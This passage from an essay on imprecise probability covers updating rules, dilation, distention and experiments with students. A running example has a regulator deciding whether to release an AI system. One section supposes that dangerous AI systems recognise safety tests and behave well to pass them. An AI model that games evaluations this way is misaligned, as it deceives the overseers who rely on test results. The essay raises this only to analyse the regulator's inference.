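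The same thing can happen to regulators. Suppose a colleague has studied similar systems and narrowed the range to between 1% and 5%. If both use strict maximum-likelihood updating, after one pass the colleague puts the probability of danger at 0.11% and the first regulator at 0.011%. Her estimate is a tenth of his only because she had ruled out less. The bottom of her range never affected her decision under the worst-case rule with full-Bayesian updating, but under maximum-likelihood updating it is the only part that matters after a pass. Anyone who wanted the system released would therefore only need to persuade her that a very optimistic prior was possible.

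The fair coin gives Heyen's player a reason to stay near even odds for one urn. She has no such reason for the other, so it isn't absurd for a black ball to move her further there. But this defence fits badly with the worst-case rule. A draw from an urn with two white balls is still black a third of the time, so someone who wanted to protect herself against that urn before the draw has little reason to stop after seeing one black ball.

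Heyen concludes that full-Bayesian updating is the obvious alternative, as long as no prior in the set is certain about the third ball, because no evidence can change such a prior. That advice suits the regulator's single test. For a long record of many systems, a low threshold would work better, although Heyen's proof means that even a low threshold is not completely safe.

### What people do

Gilboa, Schmeidler, Jaffray and the economist Michèle Cohen later tested both rules on 106 economics undergraduates who had not studied decision theory. The researchers described Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that were blue or yellow, and the students made Ellsberg's two choices for an imaginary prize of 1,000 francs. The students then heard that someone had drawn a ball and that it was not yellow, and chose again between red and blue.

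The two rules lead to opposite bets in this last choice. With full-Bayesian updating, the worst-case chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so the student should bet on red. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the prior under which the urn had no yellow balls. Blue then has a chance of 2/3, so the student should bet on blue.

Only the 76 students whose answers pointed to more than one prior provided evidence about the updating rules. Of these, 42 (55%) made the choices that full-Bayesian updating predicts, 22 (29%) made those that maximum-likelihood updating predicts, and 12 fitted neither rule. Full-Bayesian updating fitted more students than maximum-likelihood updating in both the individual interviews and the written responses.

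This is modest support for full-Bayesian updating. The students won no real money, and most of those who bet on red the second time had also done so the first time, so some may simply have repeated their answer. The researchers also thought the result might depend on the wording of their question. Full-Bayesian updating may come more naturally when people narrow their attention to part of a problem, and maximum likelihood when they learn that something has happened, but the question mixed the two.

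More recent work uses maximum likelihood to explain mistakes. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (Suleymanov, 2025) describes a person with a best guess, the "benchmark prior", surrounded by a set of priors she can't rule out. In the basic version of the model, she isn't averse to ambiguity and acts on the benchmark alone. When evidence arrives, she finds the priors in the set that gave it the highest probability, takes the one closest to her benchmark, and applies Bayes' rule to it.

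In one of Suleymanov's examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, with at least 20 blue and at least 10 green. The person's best guess is 40 blue and 20 green. When she learns that a drawn ball isn't green, she switches to the composition with the most blue balls, 50, and gives blue a probability of 5/8. Applying Bayes' rule to her best guess would have given 4/7. Suleymanov shows that the model can reproduce several familiar errors, including base-rate neglect and confirmation bias.

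The errors would be much larger for the regulator. If her benchmark were 0.5%, with the same range of 0.1% to 10% around it, one failed test would raise her probability of danger to 50%, compared with 4.3% if she applied Bayes' rule to the benchmark.

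## Dilation, or evidence that widens the range whatever it shows

So far the regulator has known how often safe and dangerous systems pass her test. If she doesn't know this, full-Bayesian updating can leave her with a wider range after a pass and also after a failure. An experiment dilates an event *A* if, for every result *E* that it might have,

$$\underline{P}(A \mid E) < \underline{P}(A) \le \overline{P}(A) < \overline{P}(A \mid E)$$

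so that the old range lies strictly inside the new one. (In a looser version of the definition, one end of the range may stay where it was.) Because this holds for every result, the decision maker can be sure before the experiment that her range will widen.

Dilation never happens with a single prior. If one result of a test makes an event more probable, the opposite result must make it less probable, as Gong and Meng point out in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*.

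### Two tosses of a coin

The standard example is Peter Walley's, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld use it to introduce the subject. Someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss has a chance of exactly 1/2 of landing heads, but nobody knows whether the second toss depends on the first. Let *r* be the probability that both land heads, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The probability that the second toss lands heads is then

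$$P(H_2 \mid H_1) = \frac{r}{1/2} = 2r \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(H_2 \mid T_1) = \frac{1/2 - r}{1/2} = 1 - 2r$$

depending on how the first toss landed. If *r* is 1/4 the tosses are independent, and both expressions equal 1/2. If *r* is 1/2 the second toss always copies the first, and if *r* is 0 it always does the opposite. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is exactly 1/2. After the first toss, it is anywhere from 0 to 1, whichever side came up.

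Under each prior in the set, the updated probabilities average to the original 50%. With *r* at 0.4, for example, the probability of heads on the second toss becomes 80% if the first lands heads and 20% if it lands tails. But the top of the range comes from a different prior in each case. After heads, it comes from the prior on which the second toss always matches the first, and after tails, from the prior on which it never does.

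Gong and Meng give a more practical example. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, join a clinical trial in which a fair draw decides who gets which of two treatments. Before the draw, the chance that Oreta will improve more than Tang is exactly 1/2, by symmetry. After the draw, the chance depends on which treatment is better, which nobody knows, so it could be anything from 0 to 1 whichever treatment Oreta gets. The original 1/2 came entirely from the draw and contained no information about the treatments.

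The statistician Constantinos Goutis, commenting on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, argued that dilation reveals ambiguity already present in the joint probabilities of the hypothesis and the evidence, rather than introducing new uncertainty. The range for the hypothesis alone did not show this ambiguity. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed, and described dilation as a diagnostic for such hidden ambiguity. Whether a reasonable person's beliefs should widen in this way is a separate dispute.

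### When dilation happens

Wasserman and Seidenfeld's theorems concern whether a given result makes the hypothesis more probable, makes it less probable, or leaves its probability unchanged, which depends on the prior. The theorems assume that the set of priors is closed and convex, meaning roughly that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members.

An experiment with two possible results can dilate a hypothesis only if the set contains a prior under which the hypothesis and the result are independent. If the same result favors the hypothesis under every prior, as in the regulator's first test, each result moves both ends of the range in the same direction. The hypothesis then doesn't dilate, however much the priors differ on the strength of the evidence.

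A different condition guarantees dilation. If a particular result would raise the hypothesis's probability under some of the priors that make it lowest, and lower it under others, then the probability will fall below the old range under at least one of them, whether or not that result occurs. If the same is true of the priors that make the probability highest, it will also rise above the old range under at least one of those.

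Having priors that lean both ways is not enough if they also disagree a lot about the hypothesis. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, construct a case with two priors, together with all their mixtures:

| | First prior | Second prior | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 62.5% | 25% | 25% to 62.5% |
| After one result | 27.3% | 83.3% | 27.3% to 83.3% |
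| After the other result | 92.3% | 5.6% | 5.6% to 92.3% |

The two priors move in opposite directions each time. The second result widens the range on both sides, but the first leaves out the bottom of the old range, so this is not dilation. The case refutes Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler's claim that dilation can be completely characterised by how the priors near the new extremes lean, alone. Wasserman and Seidenfeld's comparison of two priors supplies the missing condition. Dilation requires the uncertainty about how the evidence and the hypothesis are related to be large compared with the uncertainty about the hypothesis itself. Here the priors start 37.5 percentage points apart, a wide gap that the new range would have to cover after either result.

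### A test that dangerous systems may recognise

Suppose a safe system still passes the regulator's test 90% of the time, but she can say only that a dangerous one passes between 10% and 95% of the time. The rate would be 10% if dangerous systems behaved in the test as they do elsewhere, and 95% if they recognised the test and behaved well in order to pass. In that case they would pass slightly more often than safe systems, which make no special effort and sometimes fail by accident.

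Each row of the table shows the updated probability of danger under her two extreme priors, for one possible pass rate among dangerous systems.

| Dangerous systems pass | 0.1% prior, after a pass | 10% prior, after a pass | 0.1% prior, after a failure | 10% prior, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.011% | 1.22% | 0.89% | 50% |
| 50% of the time | 0.056% | 5.8% | 0.50% | 35.7% |
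| 90% of the time | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 95% of the time | 0.106% | 10.5% | 0.05% | 5.3% |

After a pass, her range is 0.011% to 10.5%. After a failure, it is 0.05% to 50%. Both contain her starting range of 0.1% to 10%, so the test dilates it.

The third row shows the cause. If dangerous systems pass 90% of the time, as safe ones do, the result carries no information. If they pass less often, a pass is evidence of safety. If they pass more often, a pass is weak evidence of danger and a failure is evidence of safety. Her interval for their pass rate extends to both sides of 90%, so she does not know whether either result is evidence of safety or of danger. This is true under both the 0.1% prior and the 10% prior, which guarantees dilation.

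Releasing the system had a worst-case value of −9 before the test. That value falls to −9.5 after a pass and −49 after a failure, so she withholds the system either way. When she knew the pass rate for dangerous systems, two independent passes were enough for release.

Avoiding dilation would not be enough for her. If she lowered the top of the interval from 95% to 89%, all her priors would agree that a pass is reassuring and the dilation would disappear. But a pass would still leave an upper probability of 9.9%, and release would still be worth −8.9. The definition has a sharp cutoff at 90%, but her practical situation is almost the same on either side.

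Better information about the test would help. If the regulator learned that dangerous systems pass at most half the time, a pass would lower the upper probability to 5.8%. Wasserman and Seidenfeld distinguish two sources of ambiguity. A range may be wide because nobody has finished working out the probabilities, in which case more work can reduce or remove the dilation. It may also be a complete description of what the person believes, and then further questioning will not narrow it. The regulator's range could be of either kind, depending on whether anyone can measure how dangerous systems behave when they recognise a test.

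### Selecting priors does not always help

Maximum-likelihood updating was the permissive rule with the regulator's first test, where one pass was enough for release, but it has the opposite effect with the new test.

She now has to compare combinations of a prior probability of danger, *p*, and a pass rate for dangerous systems, *q*. The probability of a pass is

$$0.9(1-p) + pq = 0.9 + p(q - 0.9)$$

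If *q* is above 0.9, the probability of a pass grows with *p*. It is therefore highest, at 0.905, under the 10% prior with a pass rate of 95%. Under the 0.1% prior, it is at most 0.90005. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the first combination and discards every more optimistic prior, even though the highest probability under the 0.1% prior is only half a percentage point lower. This leaves a single probability of danger, 10.5%, and she withholds the system.

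Maximum-likelihood updating is also very sensitive to the top of the interval. If dangerous systems pass at most 91% of the time, it gives a 10.1% probability of danger after a pass. If they pass at most 89% of the time, it keeps the 0.1% prior and gives 0.099%, so she releases the system. Under full-Bayesian updating, the same change only moves the upper probability from 10.1% to 9.9%. Probably no one could estimate the pass rate of deceptive systems accurately enough to rely on maximum-likelihood updating.

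The 95% threshold that allowed release after a pass in the earlier example doesn't change her updated range here. It doesn't rule out the combinations that produce the two ends of the range, which is still 0.011% to 10.5%.

Worse, maximum-likelihood updating can make her lose money whatever the test shows. After a failure, it keeps the 10% prior with a pass rate of 10%, and gives a probability of 50%. Her upper probability was 10% before the test, and it will be higher after either result. Someone could exploit this with a ticket that pays $100 if the system is dangerous. Before the test, she would sell the ticket for $10.10, since no prior in her set makes it worth more than $10. After either result, she would buy it back for $10.40, losing 30 cents. This is called sure loss. Gong and Meng compare full-Bayesian updating with two rivals and find that it can never lead to sure loss, although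 it is the most prone of the three to dilation.

### Distention and constriction

Dilation concerns one event. Evidence can also drive the priors apart overall, and Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, call this distention. They measure the distance between two priors by their largest disagreement about any event:

$$d(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

An experiment distends a set if the greatest distance between any two of its members grows whatever the result.

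Neither effect implies the other. For example, dilation can occur without distention. Suppose one prior gives a candidate a 10% chance of winning an election and another gives 90%, and both treat a certain coin as fair and independent of the election. The coin and the election "match" if the coin lands heads and the candidate wins, or it lands tails and the candidate loses. Both priors give a match a probability of exactly 1/2. If the coin lands heads, a match requires a win, so its probability becomes 10% under the first prior and 90% under the second. If it lands tails, a match requires a loss, and the two probabilities are swapped. Either way, the toss extends the existing disagreement about the election to the match, which dilates the match but leaves the largest disagreement between the priors at 80 percentage points.

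For distention without dilation, Stewart and Nielsen use four possible states and an experiment that shows whether the true state is one of the first two:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prior | 10% | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| Second prior | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% |

The greatest disagreement is 10 points at the start. It rises to 16.7 points if the true state is one of the first two and to 10.7 points otherwise. Yet no experiment on these four states dilates any event.

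The regulator's new test does both. The largest gap between her priors on any event is 9.9 points before the test, 10.5 after a pass and about 50 after a failure. Stewart and Nielsen note that distention would allow a devious experimenter to keep a group from agreeing. If a panel could act only when its members' probabilities were close enough, someone who wanted to block a decision could choose an experiment bound to push those probabilities further apart.

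The opposite of dilation is constriction, in which the range narrows whatever the evidence shows. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (Caprio and Seidenfeld, 2023) proves that full-Bayesian updating never produces constriction when the experiment has finitely many possible results. The argument is short if some prior in the set attains the upper probability. Under that prior, the updated probabilities average back to the original one, so at least one result must not lower it. The upper probability after that result is therefore no lower than before. The same reasoning applies to the lower probability.

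When a test has infinitely many possible results, there are exceptions in which every result leaves a single probability inside the old range, but only if that range excludes its own endpoints. These exceptions don't help the regulator. Some tests whose only results are pass and fail will widen her range in both cases, but none can lower her upper probability in both, because a test that was certain to reassure her would give her a reason to be reassured before she ran it.

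### Sets that dilate and sets that do not

One way to avoid dilation is to choose a set of priors on which it can't occur, but one commonly used kind of set does allow it. Statisticians often start from a single distribution that they mostly trust and allow for errors in it. In a *contamination neighbourhood*, they give that distribution a weight of, say, 99% and let the remaining 1% be any distribution. According to Wasserman and Seidenfeld, these sets dilate whenever the evidence and the event are close enough to independent under the trusted distribution. If they are exactly independent, any amount of contamination causes dilation.

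Dilation can, however, be too small to affect most decisions. For two independent fair tosses with 1% contamination, the probability of heads on the second toss initially ranges from 49.5% to 50.5%. After the first toss, the range widens to about 49.0% to 51.0% whether the coin landed heads or tails, which meets the definition of dilation.

Density ratio classes, which limit how many times more probable one possibility can be than another, do not dilate, whatever their size. Suppose none of the four outcomes of the two tosses can be more than 1.02 times as probable as any other. The odds of heads on the second toss lie between 1/1.02 and 1.02, so its probability is again between about 49.5% and 50.5%. After the first toss, only two outcomes remain and the same limit applies to them, so the range stays the same. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that, among a broad family of neighbourhoods of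 the uniform distribution on an interval, density ratio classes are the only ones immune to dilation.

But in a density ratio class of more than one prior, even a coin toss has a range of probabilities, because the limit applies to every outcome. If the decision maker adds coins whose chances she knows exactly and that are independent of some ambiguous event, she loses the immunity, because she can always construct an event that a toss will dilate, similar to the match between the coin and the election. Wasserman and Seidenfeld conclude that anyone who believes in fair coins and insists on never dilating must give up sets of priors.

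A known likelihood limits dilation but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a new drug's cure rate is unknown. All the priors give a probability of 10% to each of ten equal bands, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, but they disagree about where in a band the rate is likely to be. The first patient's outcome dilates only the two middle bands. The probability that the cure rate is between 40% and 50% goes from exactly 10% to somewhere between 7.4% and 10.9% if the patient recovers, and to between 9.3% and 13.0% if not. For each of the other eight bands, at least one outcome puts the whole range above or below 10%. With a hundred equal bands, still only two would dilate, covering 2% of the scale. This is consistent with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's general finding that an event cannot dilate if some possible observation is more likely under every hypothesis inside it than under any hypothesis outside it.

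### Rules that do not dilate

The other way to avoid dilation is to change the updating rule. The three prisoners show how much can go wrong. For prisoner *a*, whose chance of survival dilates under full-Bayesian updating, Dempster's rule gave a single figure of 1/2. Another rival, the geometric rule, works with lower probabilities in the way that Dempster's works with upper ones:

$$\underline{P}(A \mid E) = \frac{\underline{P}(A \cap E)}{\underline{P}(E)}$$

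The lowest probability that the jailer names *b* is 1/3, which is also the lowest probability that he names *b* and *a* dies, so the rule makes *a*'s death certain. By symmetry, each rule gives the same result if the jailer names *c*. Prisoner *a* therefore knows in advance that the jailer's answer, whichever name he gives, will raise his chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2 under one rule and lower it to 0 under the other. Both rules avoid dilation here, but both lead to sure loss.

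A more recent proposal applies only when the hypothesis has a precise prior and the ambiguity is all in the evidence. Tang (2020), in *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with the highest likelihood that the evidence could have in each state:

$$p(s \mid E) = \frac{p(s)\, \max_{t} p_t(E \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} p(s')\, \max_{t} p_t(E \mid s')}$$

where *t* runs over the possible interpretations of the evidence. The result is always a single probability, so it can't dilate.

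In Tang's main example, someone tosses a fair coin and sends the player a message about how it landed. The message is true if a ball drawn from an urn is red and false if it is blue, and the player knows nothing about the mixture of colours. If the message is "tails", the probability of tails under full-Bayesian updating now ranges from 0 to 1. Under Tang's rule, the message could have had a likelihood of 1 if the coin landed tails, since every ball might be red, and also 1 if it landed heads, since every ball might be blue. These likelihoods are equal, so the probability stays at 1/2. This seems a sensible way to treat a message that might be worthless.

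Tang's rule works badly for the regulator. Suppose her prior probability of danger is 10%, and the pass rate for dangerous systems is between 10% and 95%. The rule uses whichever pass rate makes the result most likely for a dangerous system, which is 95% after a pass and 10% after a failure. Her probability of danger therefore rises to 10.5% after a pass and 50% after a failure. Because it rises either way, she again faces a sure loss. The symmetry between heads and tails hides this problem in the coin example, but it appears here because the pass rate is fixed for safe systems and varies only for dangerous ones.

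Tang also gives an example with three equally likely states in which every prior in the set gives the first state an updated probability of 4/9, but the new rule gives it 1/3. So a person who uses the rule can reach a probability that none of her updated priors gives. Tang proves that someone who designs the evidence, and is free to make it ambiguous, can get almost everything they want from a person who uses the rule. This would be a serious weakness if a system's developer also designed its safety test.

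The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed another alternative, the proxy rule. According to Tang, it also never makes an unambiguous event ambiguous. Gul and Pesendorfer base it on an axiom called "not all news is bad news". Under the worst-case rule, dilation makes all news bad. For example, a bet on the second of the two tosses is worth half the prize before the first toss and nothing after it, whichever way the first toss lands. Tang's own rule also violates the axiom. In the regulator's case, releasing the system looks worse to her after the test, whether the system passes or fails.

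The proxy rule fails a condition that Tang thinks an updating rule should meet. If an option's payoff improves in a state that the evidence hasn't ruled out, the improvement should matter at least as much after the evidence as before, because the evidence has ruled out other possibilities. Tang shows that no updating rule can meet this condition in general for decision makers who follow the worst-case rule when the hypothesis is also ambiguous, as it is in the regulator's case.

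A range can also narrow without any evidence about the world. Caprio and Seidenfeld discuss a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot in which the members of a group repeatedly replace their opinions with weighted averages of everyone's. Under mild conditions, the group reaches a consensus. If two advisers who put the probability of danger at 0.1% and 10% settled their disagreement this way, they would remove the ambiguity without learning anything about the system, and the regulator's decision would depend on how much the advisers trusted each other.

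## Whether beliefs should dilate, and whether people's do

Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable person's beliefs should ever dilate, though nobody disputes the mathematics. In *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), Roger White described a case in which dilation looks absurd and concluded that holding a set of priors is irrational.

### White's coin

A woman has no idea whether a claim is true, so her range of probabilities for it is wide, say 10% to 90%. A friend who knows the answer writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting the true one on heads. He paints over the coin's original markings so that she can't tell heads from tails. Then he tosses it, and it lands with the claim facing up.

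The coin has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. White's argument rests on five premises:

- Before the toss, her range for the claim is 10% to 90%.
- Before the toss, her probability of heads is exactly 1/2.
- Once she sees the claim facing up, she knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so both must have the same range.
- Seeing the claim facing up is no evidence about whether it is true, so its range stays at 10% to 90%.
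- Seeing the claim facing up is no evidence about how the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

These premises contradict each other, because a range of 10% to 90% is not a probability of 1/2. White rejects the wide range. He thinks someone with no evidence either way should follow the principle of indifference and give the claim a probability of 1/2, so nothing needs to change when the coin lands.

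Full-Bayesian updating gives up the last premise instead. Let *c* be the probability that one of her priors gives to the claim. The claim faces up if the coin lands heads and the claim is true, or if the coin lands tails and the claim is false, so

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{claim faces up}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}c}{\tfrac{1}{2}c + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)} = c$$

Her probability for heads now has the same range as her probability for the claim, 10% to 90%. If the denial had landed face up, her probability for heads would have been 1 − *c*, which has the same range. She can therefore predict before the toss that looking at the coin will replace her precise 1/2 with this very wide range.

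The formula also confirms the premise that her range for the claim stays the same. Each side of the coin is equally likely to land face up whether or not the claim is true, so the claim's probability is unchanged under every prior. The only things left to dispute are the premise about heads and the wide range itself.

### Whether the marking is evidence about the coin

The philosopher James Joyce defends sets of priors by rejecting that premise. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler report his reply to a version of the case in which a second coin, of unknown bias, replaces the claim. Someone tosses both coins and announces whether they match. Joyce says one event can seem uninformative about another either because the two are independent or because nobody knows how they are connected. He thinks the announcement is connected to the fair coin in this unknown way, and calls it "highly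 evidentially relevant" to that coin even for someone who knows nothing about the other coin.

In Pedersen and Wheeler's more formal version, if the second coin has probability β of landing heads, then after the announcement of a match the fair coin has probability β of having landed heads. The fair coin's probability stays at 1/2 only under a prior where β is 1/2. So anyone who treats the announcement as independent of the fair coin is assuming something false under most of the priors in the set. If the announcer chose his words at random, the announcement would be independent of the fair coin, and there would be no dilation.

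This explains where the contradiction comes from, but White could accept all of it. He argued that a wide range for the claim forces an implausible change in the probability of heads, and the algebra confirms that the change is forced. Anyone defending the set has to argue that the change is reasonable.

Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum argue that our intuition is also wrong in parallel cases with single priors. Suppose a colleague who knows whether the regulator's AI system is dangerous labels a fair coin as in White's example, with the true word ("dangerous" or "safe") on heads and the false one on tails. The coin lands with "dangerous" facing up. If the regulator's only prior gives danger a probability of 10%, she should think that this word is probably false. Since the false word is on tails, her probability of heads should fall from 50% to 10%. The intuition that she has learned nothing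 about the toss is therefore wrong even though she has only one prior.

With her full range of 0.1% to 10%, the probability of heads would be between 0.1% and 10% if the coin showed "dangerous", and between 90% and 99.9% if it showed "safe". Neither range contains 1/2, so this is not dilation. In White's case, dilation occurs only if the range for the claim extends to both sides of 1/2.

A defender of White can reply that the marking is evidence only for someone who has an opinion about the claim. The woman in his story has none, so she doesn't know whether the marking favours heads or tails, and perhaps she should leave the probability of heads unchanged. I think the two sides disagree mainly about whether complete ignorance of the evidence's direction is a reason for no change or a reason to allow a change in either direction. Probability theory doesn't settle this. The disagreement is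 much the same as the earlier one about whether the regulator may replace her set of priors with an average.

White's case adds a known chance to that disagreement. The woman starts with a 1/2 chance of heads, and people are rightly reluctant to abandon known chances. But a known chance is a good guide only for someone who has no evidence about the outcome. If her friend tossed the same marked coin a thousand times, it would show the claim about five hundred times, and those tosses would be either all heads or all tails, so a probability of 1/2 would not match the frequency of heads among them. I think this is a good reason to side with Joyce, although it depends on comparing her toss only with others that showed the claim, since about half of all thousand tosses would still be heads.

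### Pedersen and Wheeler's compromise

Pedersen and Wheeler think that Joyce and White are each half right. With a single prior, two events are independent exactly when learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. With a set of priors, these two conditions are no longer equivalent. Two events are *completely independent* if they are independent under every prior. One event is *irrelevant* to another if learning whether it happened leaves the other's range of probabilities unchanged, even though the probabilities under individual priors may change within that range.

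They illustrate the difference between irrelevance and independence with a thick coin that lands heads 30% of the time, tails 30% and on its edge 40%. Someone tosses it twice, announcing "black" for heads and "white" for tails. When it lands on its edge, he announces either colour, and we don't know how he chooses. The probability that his second announcement is "black" lies between 30% and 70% whatever the first one was, so the first is irrelevant to the second. But the two may not be independent, because he might repeat his first colour if the second toss lands on its edge.

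They accept both Joyce's point that the announcement of a match and the fair coin are not independent and White's point that the announcement is irrelevant to the coin. They describe a set of priors that keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 after the announcement. They call dilation "improper" when it happens only because the set fails to reflect something the person knows about how the events are related.

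However, the compromise does not work in the other direction. Everyone agrees that learning how the fair coin landed should widen the range for a match, since the other coin might have any bias. But heads and a match both start at exactly 1/2 under every prior. If heads stays at exactly 1/2 after a match, then every prior gives "heads and a match" a probability of 1/4. That makes the two events independent, so learning that the fair coin landed heads could not change the probability of a match either. Pedersen and Wheeler acknowledge that they need a different construction for that direction. A person who reasoned their way would use one set of priors to find the probability of heads after a match and another to find the probability of a match after heads. They offer the proposal mainly to show that the theory is flexible and that the dispute is about choosing a model.

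To show that keeping 1/2 is also safe in practice, they describe a game that the philosopher Clark Glymour suggested to them. A player has a fair coin, and her opponent has a coin whose bias never changes. Each round they toss both coins, and the opponent announces whether they match. If they do, she guesses whether both are heads or both are tails, and wins or loses one euro. If she guesses by tossing another fair coin, she breaks even on average, whatever the bias. If she guesses in any other way and the opponent knows her strategy before he chooses the bias, he can bankrupt her.

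But she is safe because her guesses are random, and her beliefs have little to do with it. Someone who gave heads a probability of 1/2 after a match would expect to do equally well by guessing at random or by saying "heads" every time. If the opponent's coin landed heads only 10% of the time, saying "heads" every time would lose her an average of 80 cents per matching round. A player with a wide range of probabilities who followed the worst-case rule would see that danger and guess at random. The game therefore seems to support dilated beliefs at least as well as undilated ones. Random guessing also breaks even in Walley's example of two tosses with an unknown connection, where Pedersen and Wheeler agree that beliefs should dilate.

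The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation more directly. As Pedersen and Wheeler describe his theory, it always uses the most precise estimate available, which would keep the coin at 1/2. As a result, the theory conflicts with Bayes' rule.

### Wider ranges and worse knowledge

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele distinguish a wider range from worse knowledge, and the two clearly differ in White's case. Part of the discomfort with the case comes from the thought that evidence has left the woman knowing less, but she has learned that how the coin landed is connected to whether the claim is true. Finding out that the claim was true would have told her nothing about the coin before the toss, but now it would tell her exactly how the coin landed. Her range for heads is wide because she doesn't yet know whether the claim is true.

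This answers the charge that she has lost information, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. Under the worst-case rule, she values a bet on heads at half the prize before the toss and a tenth afterwards. Whether she should have paid not to look at the coin is a separate question about planning.

Gong and Meng relate dilation to Simpson's paradox, in which one treatment has a better record than another in a whole population but a worse record in every subgroup. This can happen when doctors give the two treatments to the subgroups in different proportions, so the overall figures compare different mixtures of patients. Dilation looks paradoxical for a similar reason. In Walley's two tosses, the prior that gives the highest probability of heads depends on which side faces up. The comparison makes dilation less mysterious, but it doesn't settle whether she was right to hold such a wide set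 of priors.

### Betting after a message that may be false

Economists have tested something very close to White's case in the laboratory. In *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (2019), a draft of an article published four years later, Shishkin and Ortoleva had Princeton undergraduates bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. A correct bet paid 20 dollars. The computer drew the ball and then displayed a message about its colour. The message was true if a chip drawn from a bag with an unknown mixture of two colours was one colour, and named the wrong colour if the chip was the other. The ball corresponds to White's coin, and the truth of the message to his claim.

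Suppose a student thinks the chance that a message is true is between 20% and 80%. Before the message, each colour has a probability of exactly 1/2. After the message "red", each colour's probability is between 20% and 80%. If she follows the worst-case rule and cares only about average winnings, she should value the bet at 10 dollars before the message and 4 dollars after it, whichever colour the message names and whichever colour she bets on.

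Maximum-likelihood updating makes the same prediction here. Every prior gives each message a probability of 1/2, so the rule discards none of them. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between the two rules, but its results could be evidence against both.

Shishkin and Ortoleva measured these values by asking the students to choose between the bet and a series of sure amounts, first without a message and then with one. They also asked for the value of a bet on an urn of unknown composition. They classed students who valued this bet clearly less than one on the 50/50 urn as ambiguity-averse, and those who valued it clearly more as ambiguity-seeking. They analysed the answers of 89 of the 91 students.

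| Attitude to ambiguity | Students | Lowered their value after the message | Did not change it | Raised it | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 35 | 31% | 57% | 11% | 0 |
| Neutral | 37 | 3% | 68% | 30% | 0 |
| Seeking | 17 | 12% | 29% | 59% | +$1 |

Both rules predict that everyone in the first row would lower their value. Most did not change it, and the more averse students were no more likely to change it than the mildly averse ones. The results for the ambiguity-seeking students fit the theory better, though there were only 17 of them. People who judge a bet by its best case should like it more once its range has widened.

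Eleven of the averse students lowered their value, as predicted, and four raised it. If each of those 15 had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in eight, so this is very weak evidence of a tendency in the predicted direction. The design may also exaggerate this tendency, because a student who carelessly gave too high a value for the 50/50 bet at the start would look ambiguity-averse and would then appear to lower that value after the message.

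When the researchers asked what the message was worth, about half of the averse students gave an answer compatible with zero, and 37% were willing to give up some of their potential winnings to avoid it.

The published version, *Ambiguous information and dilation* (2023), reports the same pattern. Ambiguity-averse people do not change their valuations, while ambiguity-seeking people raise theirs substantially.

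The students did not ignore every message. In another part of the experiment, the ball came from an urn of unknown composition, and 34% of the averse students raised their valuations after the message while 17% lowered them. Neither updating rule makes a general prediction for this case, because the range can widen, stay the same or even shrink to a point, depending on how the student thinks the urn and the message are related. Suppose she has two priors. Under the first, the ball has a 20% chance of being red and the message has an 80% chance of being true, and under the second these figures are swapped. After the message "red", both priors give red a probability of 1/2, so the ambiguity disappears.

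### Other experiments

*An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity* (Wada and Kato, 2024) tests for dilation in repeated draws from the same ambiguous urn. It models a person's beliefs with a contamination neighbourhood, which allows almost any dependence between draws. If the person's trusted distribution treats the two colours symmetrically, seeing one ball of either colour should widen the range of probabilities for the next. Ambiguity-averse people should then lower their valuations, and ambiguity-seeking people should raise theirs.

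In the first experiment, 66 undergraduates priced a bet that paid 1,500 yen, first for a 50/50 urn and an ambiguous urn, and then for the ambiguous urn after an imagined draw of each colour. Those who valued the ambiguous urn less than the 50/50 urn tended to raise their price after the draw, which was the reverse of the prediction. A second experiment, with 41 students and real draws, gave similar results.

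This is weaker evidence against dilation than it looks. The first comparison subtracts the price of the 50/50 urn from the price of the ambiguous urn, and the second subtracts the price of the ambiguous urn from the price after a draw. If a student names too low a price for the ambiguous urn, the first difference goes down and the second goes up, so careless answers alone would produce the reversal. Shishkin and Ortoleva warned of the same problem in their own data, where it favoured the theory. One comparison in Wada and Kato's second experiment doesn't have a shared price. It compares the student's initial attitude to ambiguity with the change in price between the first and second draws, and the relationship is not statistically significant (p = 0.646).

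The urn in the second experiment was also hardly ambiguous. Blindfolded students filled most of it with the contents of six bags, each holding five balls of one colour, from a box with equal numbers of blue and white bags, so anyone could in principle work out the probability of each mixture. Drawing a blue ball and returning it should then have raised the probability of blue on the next draw from 50% to about 54% or 55%. But after the first draw, 16 of the 41 students said the opposite colour was now more likely, and only two said the same colour was.

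Wada and Kato see an indirect sign of dilation in the students' answers to another question. One student said after the first draw that seeing the colour had made prediction harder, and nine said so after the second. This may reflect a growing sense of ambiguity, or just ordinary confusion.

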